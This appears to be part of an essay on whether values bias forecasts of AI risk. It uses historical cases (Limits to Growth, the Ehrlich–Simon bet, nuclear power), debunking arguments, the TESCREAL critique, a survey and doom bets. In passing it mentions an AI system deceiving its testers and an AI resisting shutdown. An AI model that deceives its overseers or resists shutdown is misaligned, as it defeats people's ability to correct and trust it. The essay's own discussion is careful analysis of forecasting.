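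Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will. It may be hard to agree on whether they have. If an AI system raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, for example, that might not count as persuading people to act against their own interests, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, people often give to charity voluntarily. They also say that AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded, so clear evidence of such persuasion should make them less confident that people will stay in control.

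The critique also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the predictions are accurate.

Bostrom's hypothesis has no deadline, so no number of safe inventions could refute it. It could still lose support if, for example, cheap defences against engineered diseases consistently arrived before the means to engineer such diseases. Bostrom leaves the question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. A pessimist who believes after every safe AI release that disaster is still coming, and can't say what would be reassuring, lets no evidence count against the forecast, just like an optimist who explains away every accident.

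We can also ask optimists whether they would still want AI development to continue at full speed if the risk of extinction were 20%. Aaronson, who would accept at most 2%, would presumably say no. Anyone who says yes is relying on a moral premise about progress, and a better estimate of the base rate would not change their position unless it put the risk above 20%.

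## What happened when earlier technology forecasts followed values?

Nobody can check most forecasts about advanced AI yet, but the deadlines of many older technology forecasts have passed. In the 1970s, people argued over whether the world was running out of resources and whether nuclear power would replace other fuels. Those who expected disaster mostly wanted restraint, and those who expected abundance mostly wanted growth, much as in the debate about AI. For three of these disputes, there are good records of what each side assumed and what happened afterwards.

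### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome. The Club was an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials who worried about the world's long-term problems. The team built a computer model, World3, to simulate how population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution would affect one another up to 2100.

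The "standard run" in *The Limits to Growth* assumed no great change in people's values or in how the world economy works. In this run, industry uses up the easily extracted resources, so companies have to put more and more of their capital into mining, until they can't replace their worn-out machinery. Industrial output then collapses, farms lose the fertiliser and fuel they depend on, and the death rate rises. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden fall in population and industry.

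The team wrote that anyone who calls one computer run "better" than another is adding personal preferences, and they stated their own. They wanted a world that avoids sudden collapse and meets everyone's basic material needs, and they thought this required deliberate limits on growth. They called technological optimism the most common and most dangerous reaction to their findings.

Their best-known critics worked in a science policy unit at the University of Sussex. In *Thinking about the future* (1973), Cole, Freeman and colleagues examined the model part by part, and American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls their book the most carefully argued rebuttal. These critics had values too. MacNeil (2025) writes in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* that they hoped technology would allow growth without environmental collapse, and that they complained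 that the MIT team had ignored inequality between rich and poor countries.

The two groups' values probably influenced their assumptions about technology the most. The MIT team tested optimistic assumptions, but mostly as single improvements. In one run they doubled the stock of resources and, from 1975, cut the resources needed per unit of output to a quarter. Growth still ended, this time because of pollution.

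A simple calculation shows why single improvements achieve so little. The team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Suppose industrial output then grows by 4% a year, a rate chosen for illustration:

| Assumption | How long resources last |
|---|---|
| Output stays constant | 250 years |
| Output grows 4% a year | 61 years |
| Same growth, twice the resources | 78 years |
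| Same growth, twice the resources, a quarter of the use per unit of output | 112 years |
| Same growth, original resources, use per unit falls 5% a year | they never run out |

In the last row, total use shrinks by about 1% a year, and all future use adds up to less than 100 years of use at the 1970 rate. The Sussex group made essentially this objection, arguing that the MIT team had let problems grow exponentially while technology improved only in steps, and that continuous improvement in resource use, farming and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

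Neither assumption came straight from the data. The MIT team had some evidence that improvement gets harder. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost a hundred times as much as removing 30% of it. The Sussex group could point to a long history of inventions, but nobody could show that the next ones would arrive in time. MacNeil accuses the Sussex group of demanding precise data from the MIT team while taking technical progress on faith. He is not neutral, because he wants innovation research to give up the goal of endless growth, but the inconsistency he describes would be a fault whatever his motives.

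The MIT team's omissions also mattered. World3 has no prices, and economists such as Robert Solow thought this made its results too pessimistic, because when a metal becomes scarce, its price rises and companies look for substitutes. World3 also has no countries, wars or political processes, and the team said that ignoring wars and epidemics made the results too optimistic.

As Herrington (2021) points out in *Update to Limits to Growth*, *The Limits to Growth* said that growth would end before 2100, and the curves in its graphs turn down only after 2000. In the business-as-usual scenario, she adds, living standards stop rising around the present and fall sharply from about 2030. People often say, wrongly, that the book predicted collapse by 2000. About two years after it appeared, Time reported that it had predicted mass suffocation or starvation "soon after the turn of the century" unless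 growth stopped. Others have wrongly claimed that it predicted the exhaustion of resources by 1990.

The team also declined to give exact dates. They compared their work to predicting that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without saying how high it will go. But they made some claims that events could refute. They wrote that growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", if the system didn't change. They also expected about 7 billion people by around 2000, barring a sharp rise in deaths. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

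Herrington compared data on ten variables, including population, food and pollution, with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. She counted how often each scenario was among the closest matches:

| Scenario | What happens | Closest matches |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Twice the resources | collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technical progress | decline, but no collapse | 7 |
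| New social priorities and technology | stable population and high welfare | 3 |

For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count. Most of the values in all four scenarios were within 20% of the data, which Herrington considers a tribute to the original team. But the scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so on data up to then, a forecaster who expected collapse and one who expected a gentle decline could both claim success. The third scenario also supports part of the Sussex critique, because assuming that technology improves by 4% every year turns the collapse into a milder decline. In that scenario, the rising cost of technology eventually ends growth.

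Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, instead adjusted the model to fit about fifty years of data. Their version shows a lack of resources causing a collapse between 2024 and 2030, though they warn that the timing is unreliable. The fit improved only modestly, with an overall error measure falling from 0.33 to 0.27, and some fitted values are hard to take literally, such as a labour force participation rate of 102%. Herrington's data, by contrast, fitted the business-as-usual scenario less well than the two scenarios that assume twice the resources or faster technical progress.

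More data may not settle the cause soon. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that some of World3's main assumptions are hard to assess with available data, including those about resources and pollution, the two parts of the model that produce the collapses.

Herrington is a member of the Club of Rome, and the UC Davis Road Ecology Center quotes her as saying that in discussing such scenarios "we are ultimately talking about values". Choosing between the scenarios does depend on values, but measuring which one the world has followed does not. In her comparison, the future she wants, the one with new social priorities, was the worst match for what had happened.

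### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Nothing on that scale happened. The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich's outlook was mistaken, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials.

Ehrlich, with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the five together cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. Their combined price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

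Ehrlich wanted governments to limit population growth, while Simon thought more people were a good thing, both for their own sake and because they would have more ideas. Each man's forecast suited his politics, but in Simon's case the evidence seems to have come before the policy. He had once worked on ways to lower birth rates because he feared population growth, and he changed his mind after finding little evidence that it made countries poorer.

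Ehrlich expected prices to rise because he assumed that more people would want more of a limited supply. Simon expected any rise to be temporary because he assumed that higher prices would lead people to find new deposits and cheaper substitutes. Neither assumption is much help in predicting prices over a particular ten years, when recessions, wars and cartels can move them more than scarcity does. Tin, for instance, became much cheaper after the 1985 collapse of an international agreement that had propped up its price.

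Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won if the two men had made the same bet in other years. They used prices from 1900 to 2008 and started a new bet every year:

| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 99 | 84 |
| Share won by Ehrlich | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade Simon bet on was one of the fifteen worst for Ehrlich. Ehrlich's best decade was the last in the data, 1998 to 2008. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky.

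Earlier writers had reached the opposite conclusion from similar prices. McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won bets over five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century. Mark Perry found that Simon would have won again from 1990 to 2000. Neither analysis included the steep rise in prices after 2000, which explains some of the disagreement.

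The winner also depends on whether the bets cover single decades or the whole century. Suppose prices rise by 10% in each of six decades and fall by 30% in each of the other four. Ehrlich wins six of the ten ten-year bets, but prices end up 57% lower, so Simon wins the bet on the whole century.

The 99 bets also overlap. Two bets that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, and a price spike in one year affects both the bet that ends that year and the one that begins then. The data contain only ten separate decades, and ten tosses of a fair coin give at least six heads about 38% of the time. Ehrlich's 61.6% win rate is therefore good evidence that Simon's victory wasn't inevitable, but weak evidence that metals usually become scarcer.

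The original bet is weaker evidence still. Suppose Simon's theory gave a 60% chance that the price would fall in a given decade and Ehrlich's theory gave 40%. Someone who began with equal credence in the two theories should move to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

after Simon's win. That is a small change for a result that so many people have treated as proof. Even perfect knowledge of metal prices would say little about Ehrlich's other fears, such as the loss of species.

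When the two sides discussed a second bet in the 1990s, they couldn't agree on what to measure. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed fifteen trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. The two sides might have made similar forecasts for every item on both lists. They disagreed about which items would show that the world was getting worse, and that is partly a moral question.

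### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also looked forward to longer lives and an end to famine. Some historians think he had nuclear fusion in mind, not the fission reactors that companies later built. Either way, he was expressing a hope, so the AEC's later forecasts of reactor numbers are a better test. In the early 1970s it expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had 104.

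The Atomic Energy Commission had an interest in high forecasts because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Many of its staff also sincerely believed that abundant energy would make people healthier and richer. Opponents feared accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons, and some disliked the large, centralised institutions that nuclear power seemed to need.

Much of the forecast depended on demand for electricity, which had been growing by about 7% a year. At that rate, Americans would have used 7.6 times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1970, but they used about 2.5 times as much. Forecasters had also expected reactors to become cheaper with experience, but construction costs rose steeply, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders.

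Similar problems affected estimates of safety. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, published a large study of reactor accidents that the AEC had commissioned. The team traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. Their central estimate was one meltdown per 20,000 years or so of reactor operation. The summary for general readers compared the danger of a hundred reactors with that of meteorites.

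In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group couldn't say whether the estimates of accident probability were too high or too low. It also criticised the summary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power companies' reactors had by then run for a combined total of fewer than 500 years, so Rasmussen's central estimate implied at most about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown by that date.

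One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong, since events with a 2.5% chance do happen. But understating uncertainty can make a danger look smaller than it is, even when the central estimate is right. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be one in 2,000, one in 20,000 or one in 200,000. The middle value is one in 20,000, but the average is about one in 5,400, nearly four times as high.

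The Rasmussen team also excluded sabotage, whose probability was hard to estimate, and this omission biased the result in the same direction. Leaving it out may have been the only practical choice, but a reader who took the published figure as the total risk would in effect have given sabotage a probability of zero.

The best-known forecast from the opposing side came from Amory Lovins, a physicist and environmental campaigner. In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he described a "soft path" in which Americans would use energy more efficiently and gradually replace fossil fuels and nuclear power with renewables. His values were as visible as Strauss's, since he wrote that nuclear power would be unattractive for political reasons even if it were clean, safe and cheap.

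Official forecasts from the early 1970s put American energy use in 2000 at 160 quadrillion British thermal units or more. Lovins's path put it at roughly 95, and the actual figure was about 99. His path was much less accurate about energy sources. It had renewables supplying about a third of the energy by 2000, but they supplied about 6%, mostly from hydroelectric dams and wood.

Lovins was describing what the country could do as well as predicting what it would do, so he deserves only part of the credit for the total. His values may have helped him. He wanted to avoid building power stations, so he asked what people used energy for, such as warm rooms and hot water, and looked for ways to provide these with less energy. Forecasters who wanted to build power stations had less reason to look. His values may also have made him too hopeful about renewables.

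### Outdated assumptions

Outdated assumptions, as well as values, can explain these mistakes. In *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher examined decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that a forecast's accuracy depended much more on its core assumptions than on its method. A sophisticated model did little good if it relied on an outdated assumption about growth. Ascher called the habit of keeping such assumptions after the evidence has changed *assumption drag*.

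After growth in electricity demand slowed in the mid-1970s, utilities lowered their forecasts only gradually, and for years each new forecast was still too high. They may have wanted growth, but they may also have kept using a figure that had worked for decades. Such assumption drag can occur even when forecasters don't want a particular outcome. American demographers kept assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun, and it is hard to see what they stood to gain.

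The AEC's interest in nuclear power and its outdated figure for demand would each have led it to forecast too many reactors, so we can't tell from the error alone which was to blame. A forecaster's record on other questions might help to separate the two causes. A wishful forecaster should err mainly towards what they want, while one who is slow to revise assumptions should also err in unwelcome directions.

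These three disputes can't show how often values distort forecasts, because they weren't chosen at random. People remember them for their bold claims. But the records show that values affected what both optimists and pessimists assumed and left out. Strong and obvious values are also a poor guide to who will be wrong. Simon won his bet, and Lovins came much closer to the country's total energy use than the official forecasters did.

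The Sussex group's approach is probably more useful than inspecting a forecaster's motives. They identified the assumption that most affected the forecast and asked what would happen if it were false. A forecast of AI timelines might assume, for instance, that spending on computing power will keep growing at its present rate. Anyone can substitute slower growth and see how much the predicted date changes, without knowing whether the forecaster welcomes or fears AI.

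## Does the origin of a belief about AI risk count against it?

People who disagree about AI often explain each other's beliefs instead of answering them. They may attribute fear of extinction to watching too many films, or a lack of fear to owning shares in AI companies. Such an explanation can be true and still be irrelevant to whether the belief is correct. The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from.

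Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses the example of speculation that Karl Marx became interested in alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. But a critic of Marx's view that capitalism alienates workers would still have to find a flaw in the reasons he gave.

Origins do sometimes matter. If you learned that you had chosen a belief by tossing a coin, you would have no reason to keep it. A *debunking argument* applies the same thought to less obvious causes:

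1. X explains why Maya believes that AI will destroy humanity.
2. X does not track the truth about whether it will.
3. Therefore, as far as Maya's belief rests on X, it has no support.

A process tracks the truth if different facts would tend to make it produce a different belief. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother whose admiration for her son doesn't track the truth, because she would admire what he did even if he had done the exact opposite.

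Many causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because* (White 2010), the narrator believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Similarly, someone may fear AI because she read about a system that deceived its testers.

The first premise is also harder to establish than people often assume. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. To debunk a belief, X has to explain it so fully that no truth-tracking process played a part. Marx's illness may only have drawn his attention to a problem he had other reasons to believe existed, or led him to look for good reasons and find them.

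### What debunking does to a probability

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An expert tells her that it will, and she thinks the expert is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%.

She then discovers that the expert would have predicted catastrophe whatever the facts were. The prediction was equally likely either way, so her credence returns to 5%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the prediction isn't evidence of safety either.

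Usually she will only suspect a bias. Suppose an unbiased expert has an 80% chance of predicting catastrophe if one is coming and a 20% chance if not, while a biased expert has an 80% chance either way. If she thinks this expert is as likely as not to be biased, she should put the chance of the expert predicting catastrophe at 80% if one is coming and 50% if not. After hearing the prediction, her credence in catastrophe should be about 8%.

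Shared origins can also make a consensus weaker evidence, even when nobody is biased. Three experts who reached the same conclusion independently would raise her credence from 5% to 77%. If the second and third only took the first one's word, her credence should stay at 17%, the level the first expert's conclusion alone supports.

### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have made the most ambitious attempt to explain beliefs about AI by their origins. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology transforming human life. "Rationalism" here means an online community devoted to better reasoning.

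*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, sets out their main claim, which is that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI.

There is some evidence that these movements influenced AI companies. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky, a leading figure in the rationalist community, with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres describes OpenAI's rival Anthropic as "essentially an EA [effective altruist] company".

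Explaining why people want to build AGI doesn't explain why some of them expect it to kill everyone. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same set of ideologies. If so, those ideologies can't explain why boosters expect paradise and doomers expect extinction. They could explain what the groups have in common, such as the belief that superhuman AI is possible and would change everything. Many people in both groups also have other grounds for that belief, including measurements of AI systems' progress.

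The link with eugenics is even less relevant to a forecast. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and people who oppose eugenics still use them. Whether an AI system would resist being switched off depends on the system, not on the beliefs of the thinkers who influenced its designers.

The history may matter more to moral premises. Kahane thinks a belief's origin matters most when people have run out of reasons and are relying on intuition. Someone might feel, without being able to say why, that a galaxy full of enhanced posthumans would be far better than a modest human future. If that feeling came from a movement that ranked people by their supposed quality, they have a reason to distrust it. A p(doom) that somebody chose because it felt right can be doubted in the same way.

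Gebru also applies the label very widely. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Gebru responded that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2023). If writing about rogue AI is enough to make someone a TESCREAList, then TESCREALism can't explain why people write about rogue AI. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* similarly questions whether the label is informative.

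It would help to know how many people came to fear AI without any connection to transhumanism or effective altruism. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, write that existential risk research took shape around 2000 among transhumanists who wanted advanced AI but feared it could destroy humanity. Effective altruists later brought money and researchers, and then people from outside both groups joined, some of them for different reasons. It is harder to debunk these newcomers' beliefs by pointing to where they came from, though some newcomers may have learned the arguments from earlier members of the field.

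The arguments of Gebru and Torres should be judged by the same standard as the arguments they criticise. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also object to AGI because its applications are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge or a medicine because they know what it is for, so this is a serious safety concern. It would be a mistake to dismiss it because Gebru dislikes the companies involved or to accept it because of what eugenicists believed.

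### Religion, fiction and marketing

Critics often compare fear of AI with religious belief in the end times. Both involve an approaching end, a few people who foresee it, and perhaps a paradise for the survivors. But a resemblance between two beliefs doesn't show that one caused the other, or that they have equally little support. The American preacher William Miller, for example, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. Almost nothing that happened around him could have changed that date, whereas a forecaster who relies on safety tests of AI systems would presumably make a different forecast if the results had been different.

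Beard and Hobson make a more careful comparison, with the ancient story of a great flood, in which human failings bring on a single sudden disaster and one man survives because he was warned. They see the same pattern in speculation about a hastily built AI that wipes humanity out. They don't conclude that such ideas are wrong, but they point out that a slow disaster with nobody to blame makes a worse story and gets less attention. A forecaster who thinks a sudden AI takeover is much more likely than a gradual loss of control could reasonably check whether it seems likelier only because it is easier to picture.

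Science fiction influenced the subject. According to Beard and Hobson, artists and novelists were the first to describe human extinction from natural causes, and scientists began to worry about it later. But ideas from fiction can turn out to be right. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Leo Szilard read in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The novel may have helped him see what a chain reaction could do, but experiments established that one was possible. Films explain the fears of people who know little else about AI better than they explain the fears of people who have studied it.

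Some critics also claim that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to encourage regulations that small competitors can't afford. Companies plainly have these motives. But the fear is older than the products, and Altman's remarks suggest that people who worried about AI inspired OpenAI. Many people who give warnings also have nothing to sell. The marketing explanation is best used as a reason to discount what companies say in public. If a company would issue the same warning about a harmless system, the warning is no evidence of danger. But a warning is harder to explain as advertising if it leads the company to delay a profitable product.

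### Money, denial and careers

People most often attribute low estimates of AI risk to financial interests. Medical trials funded by manufacturers favour the product more often than other trials do, which is good evidence that such interests can affect research. Andreessen's investment firm has put money into AI companies, so readers have a reason not to rely on his word that AI is safe. But anyone can examine his argument that AI is a program people own and control, and its merits don't depend on his investments.

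Money also doesn't explain why people with no stake in AI are unconcerned. Most of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were superforecasters, not AI executives. And if critics use the profit motive to explain both a company's warnings and its reassurances, it explains neither very well. They would need to show why the company gains from a particular statement at the time it makes it.

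It is unclear whether people who are unconcerned about AI risk are avoiding bad news. Experiments on wishful thinking have had mixed results, and none has directly tested forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The explanation doesn't fit the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration well, because their median forecast of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years was 30%, and people avoiding bad news would probably have given a lower figure.

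Careers are a more plausible influence. A researcher who has spent twenty years making AI more capable might find it painful to conclude that the work could kill people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that the choice of an AI career could bias researchers towards low estimates, but they do not measure this. AI safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because many would need new jobs if the danger turned out to be negligible. Attachment to progress could similarly influence an optimist, but as with a career, it is hard to tell whether the attachment came before the forecast.

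### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares mainly studied how people's beliefs change when they hear the case for AI risk. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, including that AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

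About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
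|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

An argument should move people who haven't heard it more than people who have, so ordinary learning would produce roughly this pattern. A critic might instead say that the newcomers gave in to a persuasive speaker while the experts saw through him, but the fall among experts is only two people out of ten.

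Kestin and Soares think people were updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, but a rousing speech could also have raised both their estimates and their confidence.

The answers from before the talk are more revealing, because they show no significant connection between people's estimates and their familiarity with the arguments. If hearing the arguments permanently raised estimates, people who already knew them well should have started higher than newcomers. After the talk, people who knew more gave lower estimates. Perhaps the effect of a talk wears off, people who read further find good objections, or newcomers only go to a talk with such an alarming title if they are already worried. The audience was small and chose to attend, so these results can't show which explanation is right.

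The survey therefore doesn't favor either debunking or learning. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear a strong argument for AI risk, a weak one delivered just as well, or the case against it, and survey them again six months later. If the weak argument changed people's views as much as the strong one, their new beliefs would not depend on the quality of the reasons. Even then, debunking would remove only the increase that came from the talk, an average of 12 points for the newcomers, and leave their earlier estimates unchanged.

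Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. These roles are a good reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but they don't change how the 89 people answered.

### When both sides have a story

Almost every position on AI risk can be explained by the holder's motives or background instead of the evidence. Even someone who puts the risk at a moderate 10% may only want to sound reasonable. Kahane describes a similar problem in ethics. Some philosophers use evolution to debunk moral intuitions they reject, such as the feeling that it is worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley towards him. But if an evolutionary origin discredits that feeling, it seems to discredit many of the philosophers' own moral beliefs too. Likewise, if tracing a belief about AI to temperament and upbringing were enough to debunk it, every forecast would be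 debunked.

These stories don't automatically cancel out, because some have much better support than others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and two people say it is safe. One is an executive who will get a bonus when it is released. She would call a safe system safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. The other is an auditor who earns the same fee whatever he finds. He would also call a safe system safe 90% of the time, but would call a dangerous one safe only 30% of the time. The executive's statement alone lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 18%, and the auditor's alone lowers it to about 8%.

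If the executive says the system is *dangerous*, the probability rises from 20% to 33%, because she is twice as likely to say so when it is true. That assumes she gains nothing from the warning. If a false alarm would get her just as much publicity, and she would therefore be equally likely to give the warning whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 20%.

To use a debunking story fairly, we need evidence about the particular person, such as how they are paid or whether they have ever changed their mind against their own interests. We also need to know what else supports their belief. The executive's bonus matters a great deal if she offers only her own impression that the system is safe, but hardly at all if she publishes her test results and other people can repeat the tests.

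## How can a forecast be elicited apart from the forecaster's values?

People sometimes publish a probability that suits their purposes, so economists and statisticians have often preferred to infer credences from choices. In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's belief in an event by the terms on which they would bet on it. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if someone's choices follow certain consistency rules, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities.

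The obstacle is that a choice reveals probability and utility combined. Suppose Ana is indifferent between receiving $100 if AI takes over most office jobs by 2035 and receiving $100 if it doesn't. Savage's method gives her a credence of 50%. But Ana works in an office, and $100 would be worth twice as much to her if she had lost her job. Her indifference then means that

p × 2 = (1 − p) × 1

so her credence is really one third. If she expected AI to make everything cheap, so that $100 was worth only half as much, the same indifference would imply a credence of two thirds.

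More bets won't solve the problem, because every choice stays the same if you double the probability of any possible state of the world, halve the utility of everything that happens in it, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that Savage's probabilities are unique only on the assumption that a given payoff is worth the same in every state, and no choice between bets can test that assumption. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that each choice of what to treat as constant can produce a different "unique" probability. For example, if the yen would halve in value against the dollar when AI took the jobs, bets in yen and bets in dollars would give Ana different credences.

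One remedy is to treat Ana's stated beliefs as evidence alongside her choices. Another is to study choices that affect how likely the event is, since what she would pay to prevent it separately indicates how much she minds it. But most people can do almost nothing to affect the future of AI, so researchers usually have to ask them what they believe.

### Betting on the end of the world

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and let v be how much a dollar is worth to the buyer after the event, compared with its worth otherwise. The most a buyer with credence p should pay is

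pv / (pv + 1 − p)

For someone who gives the event a 20% chance, this comes to:

| Worth of a dollar if the event happens | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 33 cents |
| The same | 20 cents |
| Half as much | 11 cents |
| Nothing | 0 cents |

The last row is extinction, which would leave nobody alive to collect on a contract. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance would therefore pay nothing for a contract that pays out if it happens, and sellers would accept any price because they would never have to pay. The market price could therefore imply a 0% probability even if every trader believed it was 20%.

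The economist Bryan Caplan partly solved this problem by having the optimist pay first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes how Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky can enjoy the $100 whether or not he is right, so he doesn't depend on a payout that would be worthless after the world ended.

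The bet is a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if humanity survives, so the terms he would accept depend on his patience as well as his credence in doom. If he values money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, the loan is attractive only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 50%. If he discounts future money by 2% a year, the threshold falls to about 35%. At 4% it is about 17%, and at 5.5% it is roughly zero, so he could accept without expecting any catastrophe. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

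Yudkowsky also had a reason to bet that was unrelated to the odds. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbeaten record.

A shorter loan is more informative, because patience matters less. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030. Over four years, even someone who discounts future money by 2% a year would need a credence of about 46% that the world will end before repayment to break even. Colbourn has also taken the pessimist's side of a €10,000 bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. The optimist is a donor who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the donor wanted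 to win more money for animal welfare, while a commenter defends the bet's size partly for its value as a public signal. Both are good reasons to bet, but they make the terms a worse guide to what the bettors believe.

Caplan adds that people who expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to. The lack of such borrowing is weak evidence against people holding a moderate p(doom). Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within four years and borrows $100 at 8% above inflation would owe $136 at the end. Their expected repayment is 80% of that, or $109, so the loan is a bad deal unless they badly want the money now.

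People can also bet on events that both bettors would survive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan bets against Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that AI will not transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky can win whether the change is wonderful or terrible, so he doesn't have to judge which it will be. However, his $5,000 will probably be worth less to him if the world becomes several times richer, and may be worth more if the world becomes much poorer.

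### Making honesty pay

A scoring rule rewards a stated probability directly. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster who reports q loses (1 − q)² points if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If her true credence is p, her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

To find the best report, take the derivative with respect to q:

−2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

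If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). It is lowest at q = p, and any other report raises it by (q − p)². The rule is therefore *proper*, meaning that she expects to do best by reporting what she believes.

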